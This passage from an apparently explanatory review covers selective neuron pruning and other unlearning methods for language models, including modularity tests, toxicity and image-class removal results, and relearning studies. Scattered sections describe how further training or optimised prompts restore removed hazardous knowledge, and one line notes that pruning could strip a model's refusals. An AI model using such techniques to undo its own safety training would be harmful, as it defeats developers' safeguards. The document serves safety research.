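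Shared vocabulary alone could explain much of the resemblance. Even a neuron with random weights responds more strongly to some tokens than to others. Two medical collections use many of the same words, so they will activate many of the same neurons even if the weights are random. The camp team ran into the same problem when they trained simple classifiers to recognise a text's genre from Mistral's average activations. The classifiers did better than chance even on an untrained copy of Mistral.

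A high overlap in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that training created specialised neurons. The change from the random model to the trained one is better evidence, though the comparison uses only one random model of each kind, and the researchers call for more rigorous statistics. The pruning results don't depend on the overlap measure. A neuron may have responded to medical words before training, but if deleting it along with others removes the trained model's medical knowledge, the model has come to rely on that group.

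### Do the selected neurons sit together?

*Modularity in Transformers* adds to separability the condition that the parts serving one function should be located together. Neurons within a layer have no meaningful order, so the researchers based their definition of "together" on MoEfication. This technique splits the feed-forward layers of a trained model into groups called experts, so that the model can save computation by running only the groups it needs.

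MoEfication compares the incoming weights of the neurons in a layer. Neurons with similar incoming weights respond to similar inputs, so they tend to be active at the same time. A clustering algorithm sorts the neurons into equal-sized groups with similar incoming weights, without using any information about subjects. The researchers made 96 groups per layer in the vision transformer and 128 in Mistral.

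They then checked whether the neurons selected for a subject were concentrated in a few groups. For each layer, they counted the selected neurons in each group, ranked the groups from most to fewest, and plotted the running total. The area under this curve, suitably scaled, is 0.5 if every group has the same number and 1.0 if one group has them all. Even when there is no real pattern, some groups get a few more neurons by chance and the ranking puts those first, which raises the area above 0.5, so the random model is a useful baseline.

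In both trained models, the selected neurons were more concentrated than in the random models. The effect was stronger in the early layers of the vision transformer and in the early and late layers of Mistral. In Mistral's middle layers, neurons with similar incoming weights were less likely to be used for the same subject. So the two methods agree most near the input and output, where a neuron's function is probably tied more closely to particular words.

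### Finding modules without naming them first

Researchers chose the subjects in all of these experiments, and a model's neurons may not divide along the same lines. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted neurons and texts into groups at the same time, using three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their algorithm moves neurons and texts between groups to make each group's neurons as active as possible on that group's texts, while keeping the groups from becoming too unequal in size. They looked at what the texts in each group had in common only after the sorting was done.

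With five groups in the 3-billion-parameter model, the themes were role-playing, information retrieval, languages other than English, writing, and mathematics with code. With more groups, broad themes split into narrower ones, such as creative and formal writing. In the largest model, a simple classifier given only the activity level of each of 20 groups assigned texts to the correct one of seven categories about 82% of the time. Using groups from an ordinary clustering algorithm gave about 80%.

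As in the 2022 study, the groups are evidence about activity. They can't show how many neurons subjects share, because Yu and colleagues require each neuron to belong to exactly one group. A neuron that serves both code and mathematics has to go in one of those groups or in a group that combines them. Still, the algorithm put mathematics and code together, which fits the idea that related abilities use related neurons.

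Human categories may also be a poor guide to larger components. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) pruned Llama 2 and two models derived from it to estimate which components matter for which datasets, and linked the datasets to cognitive skills. The components formed communities, each with its own mix of skills, but the skill clusters did not match standard psychological categories such as memory or social cognition.

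Bhandari and colleagues then trained only the community of components associated with a skill. This changed the weights more than training an equally large random set of components, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training the whole model worked best. They take this as a sign that skills are widely distributed. It is only indirect evidence on separability, since a model could store an ability in one place and still learn more of it elsewhere.

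### Training models to be modular

If ordinary training leaves abilities partly mixed, one could change the training, as Pochinkov suggested in 2023. A commenter on his report proposed adding a mild reward for modularity to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, including Schoots, did much the same in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025).

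They divide the neurons on either side of a weight table into k matching clusters and calculate

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

If C is 1, the clusters don't interact at all in that layer. A random split into k clusters gives about 1/k. A search for the best two clusters in an ordinarily trained image classifier reached only about 0.6, against 0.5 for a random split, and a small Pythia model gave similar results. Neurons can specialise in different subjects while still exchanging a lot of information, so this is consistent with the pruning results.

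For modular training, they fixed the clusters arbitrarily in advance and rewarded the network for a high C as well as for correct answers. They then switched off all but one cluster to test whether it was sufficient for a task, and switched off only that cluster to test whether it was necessary. Selective pruning tests only for necessity. In an image classifier with over 95% accuracy on every class, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks.

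Golechha and colleagues also used four clusters to fine-tune GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on Wikipedia text. The model needed only one or two clusters for most of its correct predictions, while a version fine-tuned without the reward often needed three or four. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and they leave the trade-off between modularity and performance in larger models to future work. The method also doesn't let developers choose what each cluster specialises in. A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of weapons might find it spread over three clusters that also did other useful things.

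Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the developer that choice. During training, the developer masks gradients so that each kind of data updates only chosen parts of the network. Deleting the part assigned to an ability should then remove that ability. The modular pretraining of Roland and colleagues, which uses switchable modules for dangerous knowledge, has the same purpose. The developer has to decide which abilities to isolate and label the data accordingly before training, whereas selective pruning needs only a trained model and a sample of the unwanted ability.

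## Comparison with other unlearning methods, and whether removal lasts

Many other unlearning methods also need only a trained model and some examples. Pochinkov and Schoots compared selective pruning with some of these methods on two tasks: making a language model less toxic and making an image classifier forget one class of object. Selective pruning did roughly as well as the other methods or slightly better. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test how easily further training restores a pruned model's lost ability.

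### Toxic comments

The rival in the toxicity test was task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. They fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic comments, which makes it more toxic, and then subtract the change in its weights from the original model. In its simplest form:

new weights = original weights − (toxic weights − original weights)

If moving the weights in one direction makes the model more toxic, moving them the opposite way should make it less so.

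Pochinkov and Schoots used the same model, GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and the same test procedure. Their data came from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. Comments rated 0.8 or higher formed the forget dataset, and those rated 0.2 or lower formed the retain dataset. They deleted attention neurons, half a per cent at a time, until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, the same rise that task arithmetic had caused. By then they had deleted 6.5% of them. To measure toxicity, they had the model write 1,000 comments from a provocative opening and scored them with an automatic classifier.

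| GPT-2 Large | Toxic comments | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before task arithmetic | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| After task arithmetic | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Before pruning | 3.5% | 0.08 | 18.0 |
| After pruning | 0.3% | 0.02 | 18.5 |

Pruning reduced the share of toxic comments by 91% and task arithmetic reduced it by 83%. But with 1,000 comments per method, that leaves about three toxic comments for pruning and eight for task arithmetic, a difference that could easily be chance. Task arithmetic reduced mean toxicity more, by 83% compared with 75% for pruning.

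The figures for task arithmetic also come from Ilharco's paper, since Pochinkov and Schoots did not rerun the method. The two teams got different results even for the unmodified model, so their measurements evidently differed in some way. Pochinkov's own baseline also changed, from 5.1% toxic comments for an unpruned OPT-1.3B in 2023 to 1.5% for the same model in the 2024 paper. The test suggests that the two methods are about equally good at this task, but it is too rough to rank them.

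Task arithmetic may not be a very strong baseline either. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) tests it on removing news articles, books and hazardous knowledge, and reports a negligible effect in every case. Those tasks are quite different from reducing toxicity, though.

Regardless of the scores, pruning has the advantage that nobody has to build a more toxic model. Pochinkov pointed out in 2023 that the equivalent step for a very capable AI would be to train a malicious copy, which could itself be catastrophic. He and Schoots add that fine-tuning methods can strengthen a harmful skill as well as remove it, whereas pruning only removes. This protection is limited, since someone could presumably also try to prune away a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

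They then tried Llama 2 7B, which was less toxic to begin with, so they used a different opening to get enough toxic comments to measure. One pruning step reduced toxic comments from 1.5% to 0.0%. The MMLU score fell only from 33.6 to 33.0, and perplexity barely changed.

A second step could trigger the collapse described earlier, with MMLU at 0%. Guessing would get about 25%, so the collapsed model was no longer giving usable answers. The share of toxic comments stayed at zero, so a ruined model can get a perfect score on this measure. The model's mean toxicity rose, which Pochinkov and Schoots attribute to its garbled text. They saw no such collapse when they pruned only attention neurons.

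### Forgetting rockets and mushrooms

For the image test, Pochinkov and Schoots used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and tried to remove either "rocket" or "mushroom" from a classifier. They compared the result with a model retrained from scratch without any photographs of that class. The retrained model learned nothing from those photographs, so ideal unlearning would produce a model that behaves just like it. Retraining is feasible for a small image classifier, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that it costs too much for modern language models. With those models, researchers have to rely on indirect measures.

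One of these measures is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a particular example was in its training data. Before unlearning, the attack identified 98.6% of the rocket photographs as training data. On the retrained model it still identified 3.2%, which must be false alarms. A good result is therefore close to 3.2%, not necessarily zero. An unusually low figure could even be a sign that someone had tampered with how the model handles rockets.

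The table compares selective pruning with retraining and two of the other methods. Fine-tuning here means training a little longer on the remaining classes. Selective synaptic dampening, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2023, shrinks the individual weights that matter far more to the forget data than to the rest of the data. Of the methods compared, it is the most similar to selective pruning. All figures are percentages.

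| Method | Class removed | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on removed class | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rocket | 89.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 |
| Retraining | Rocket | 90.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning | Rocket | 85.5 | 60.1 | 1.2 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | Rocket | 88.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Selective pruning | Rocket | 89.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Retraining | Mushroom | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
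| Selective synaptic dampening | Mushroom | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Selective pruning | Mushroom | 89.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

For both rockets and mushrooms, selective pruning preserved accuracy on the other classes better than any method except retraining. On rockets, it also came closest to the retrained model on membership inference, with a gap of 0.6 points, or about three of the 500 training photographs that CIFAR-100 has per class. It did less well on mushrooms. The classifier still recognised 3% of them, and several other methods came closer to the retrained model on this measure.

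This is a good result for such a simple method, but it covers only two classes, and the figures for retraining come from Foster's paper. Zero accuracy on a class is also a weak requirement, because disabling the classifier's "rocket" output would meet it without removing anything the classifier has learned about rockets.

### Signs that some of the ability remains

The obvious way to check whether pruning removes a behaviour or only hides it is to train the pruned model further and see how quickly the behaviour returns. Pochinkov and Schoots mention a measure for this, the anamnesis index, which compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget data:

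anamnesis index = relearning time of the unlearned model / learning time of the retrained model

Here "time" means the amount of training needed to get close to the original model's performance. An index near 1 suggests the unlearned model has to learn the ability from scratch, like a model that never had it. An index near 0 suggests most of the ability was still there. If the index is far above 1, the unlearning has made the ability harder to learn, which isn't the same as making the model forget it.

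Pochinkov and Schoots did not calculate the index, because retraining language models takes a lot of compute. That is a good reason to leave out the retrained model, but a weaker one for not measuring the pruned model's relearning time at all, since Pochinkov suspected in 2023 that measuring it for small changes to a model would take fairly little compute if one trained a small add-on instead of all the model's weights.

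The pruning experiments give some indirect evidence of redundancy. In 2023, Pochinkov sometimes saw accuracy rise during pruning after several steps of decline, although nobody had trained the model in between. He did not think these rises were noise. He also tracked the score that a neuron needed to be among those deleted. This cut-off normally fell as the most specialised neurons disappeared, but it too could suddenly jump, as if a new group of neurons had become specialised. One would expect such a jump if a backup mechanism had taken over. He also guessed that the pruning might have removed neurons that suppressed code. Under either explanation, the earlier deletions had left some of the coding ability intact.

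In OPT-1.3B, mean toxicity also fell at first and rose again after much more pruning, although the share of clearly toxic comments stayed low. The rise is weaker evidence that an ability had survived, because heavily pruned models write garbled text, and the Llama 2 results suggest that garbled text can raise the classifier's score.

### Unlearning as a test of interpretability

In October 2023 Pochinkov proposed using measures like these to judge interpretability methods, which try to explain what the parts of a model do. Researchers had no robust benchmarks for such methods. Suppose a method identifies a group of neurons as storing a model's knowledge of chess. If it is right, deleting those neurons should remove that knowledge and little else, and the model should take a long time to relearn chess. If the model relearns chess almost at once, the method probably found only a small part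 of that knowledge.

He considered how practical each standard unlearning measure would be for language models. Relearning time seemed reasonable to him, though measuring it could take a lot of compute. He thought any measure that required a retrained model would take too much. He also liked comparing the unlearned model's outputs on the forget data with those of a model with random weights, which helps catch methods that teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers. But a random model isn't a perfect target, because a model trained only on other tasks might still do better than chance on the forgotten one. For example, a language model that had never seen a program could probably still predict many of the English comments in one.

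A commenter objected that unlearning tests usually delete random samples or a whole class, rather than data that an adversary has chosen or manipulated. The commenter's own research had found that a method can pass the usual tests and still fail on such data. The commenter thought interpretability had the same problem, because an explanation that holds on the tested examples may fail on others. The objection also applies to selective pruning, because Pochinkov and Schoots measured code accuracy on ordinary code from GitHub, and nobody in their experiments tried to get the pruned model to program.

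### Models that relearn after pruning

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) provide the most direct evidence on relearning after neuron pruning. They fine-tuned three small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and trained the models again.

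In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, pruning lowered the F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. (F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.) After retraining for two passes through the training data, the score was back at 0.915. Neurons that responded strongly to place names had been most common in the last layer before pruning, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Many of the neurons that came to respond to place names had previously responded to related things. For instance, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well.

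So deleting a concept's neurons doesn't stop a model from learning it again with the neurons that remain. It is less clear whether the concept survived the pruning in some hidden form. Lo and colleagues needed only three passes through the data to teach the task originally, so recovery in two passes is not dramatically fast. They also retrained the model on the full task, including place names, which would teach the names even to a model that had completely lost them.

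Their ranking may not have found the right neurons in every model either. In DistilGPT2, deleting the top-ranked half lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Selective pruning uses a different score and would normally delete a few per cent of the neurons instead of half, so these results may not apply to it.

### How much does a relearning test teach?

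Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this difficulty affects the whole field. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the test they used existed, on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors. It then did significantly better on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known about. Evidently the questions share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, researchers might have concluded that it had never really forgotten.

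The form of the question also matters. Feng and colleagues used a specially optimised prompt to draw out knowledge of hazardous biology from an unlearned model. The model was correct 53.9% of the time when asked to pick the letter of the right answer, but only 26.3% of the time when it had to write the answer out. They conclude that existing tests may overstate or understate how well unlearning works, and recommend that tests add as little new information as possible and reflect how people will really use the model.

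One remedy is to compare the unlearned model's recovery with the progress of a model that never had the knowledge. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) do this in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared set of methods and tests. They also use invented authors, so they can make a suitable comparison model cheaply by fine-tuning it without the facts in question. They give both models the same further training on those facts and calculate

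R = (gain of the comparison model) / (gain of the unlearned model)

with any value above 1 counted as 1. If the unlearned model gains twice as much, R is 0.5, and it had probably kept something. With scores based on overlap with the correct text, R came to 0.48. For selective pruning, the equivalent would be a model trained without code, which is expensive but should be feasible at the size of OPT-125M.

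Dorna and colleagues used R to judge the measures of forgetting. Measures based on membership inference were good at detecting whether a model had learned the facts, but they were among the least reliable after further training or compression. This is a reason for caution about the membership inference results for rockets, although those concern an image classifier.

### Methods designed to withstand relearning

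Research in 2026 has produced an explanation of why unlearning is often so shallow. A model trained to stop saying that the capital of France is Paris could forget that fact, but it could also lose some of its understanding of what "capital" means. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report, states that this training also suppresses the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. Further training on almost any related text could then repair the general concept and restore the fact about Paris too.

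Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) develop this idea in *RepSelect*. They look at the directions in which a model's activations vary most on the forget data, known as the top principal components. For hazardous biology, these stand for broad things such as viruses, or even common words like "the", while the weaker directions represent more specialised content. They found that popular unlearning methods concentrate their changes in the same top directions as relearning does, which makes the changes easy to undo. Their own method therefore damps those directions before it updates the weights. For a list of activations a, it computes

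a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λ_i) · ⟨a, v_i⟩ · v_i

where v_i is one of the top directions, λ_i is its strength, λ_min is the strength of the weakest direction in the sum, and ⟨a, v_i⟩ is the amount of a that lies along v_i. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its size.

They compared *RepSelect* with five popular methods, using three models with 8 to 16 billion parameters and five kinds of unwanted content. After relearning, its reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was still 4 to 40 times as large as the best rival's. These multiples are large partly because relearning left so little of the rivals' effect. For responses about animal abuse, *RepSelect* reduced the probability of each token by only 13%, but these reductions multiply, so a 50-token answer keeps about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001).

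*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also finds that relearning easily reverses changes along the dominant directions, while changes along minor ones last better. Other recent methods are still vulnerable to relearning, including the one in *BLADE* (2026), which scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained performance, well ahead of its rivals. A high score straight after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that the removal will last, and selective pruning has only been scored at that point.

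None of these works tests selective pruning. No form of neuron pruning is among the nine algorithms in *OpenUnlearning* or the five methods compared with *RepSelect*. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) includes a baseline called "pruning", but it spares the neurons with the largest weights and resets a random selection of the rest, without looking for those that matter most for the unwanted material.

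It is hard to guess how selective pruning would do. It is meant to be selective in the same way as *RepSelect*, since it spares neurons that are active on everything. But its score is a ratio of forget to retain activity, and Sondej and colleagues report that the equivalent ratio for variance falls from around 4 in the top principal components to about 1.3 in the weakest. A ratio score might therefore favour the components that *RepSelect* avoids. Neurons are not principal components, so only an experiment could settle this.

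### Abilities that no dataset captures

All of these methods, like selective pruning, need examples of what the model should forget. Manipulation is hard to isolate with examples because manipulative messages also contain a lot of ordinary persuasion and small talk, and much of what makes a message manipulative depends on the reader and the situation.

Even a good dataset leaves some doubt about what the pruning removed. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether a model that has lost its coding ability has lost its knowledge of programming principles or only its ability to handle text laid out like code. Their accuracy figures can't show which. A first test could be to ask the pruned model to explain an algorithm in plain English.

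A model may also fail to show the unwanted behaviour while it reads the examples, so the relevant neurons could stay inactive. Sondej and colleagues first train a temporary add-on to bring the behaviour out. Leaving out this step made little difference for hazardous knowledge, but it removed 14–66% of the benefit for facts about real people, flattery and animal abuse. Selective pruning has no such step. It records which neurons are active while a model reads toxic comments, and some of these may be neurons that detect toxicity, which a developer would probably want to keep.
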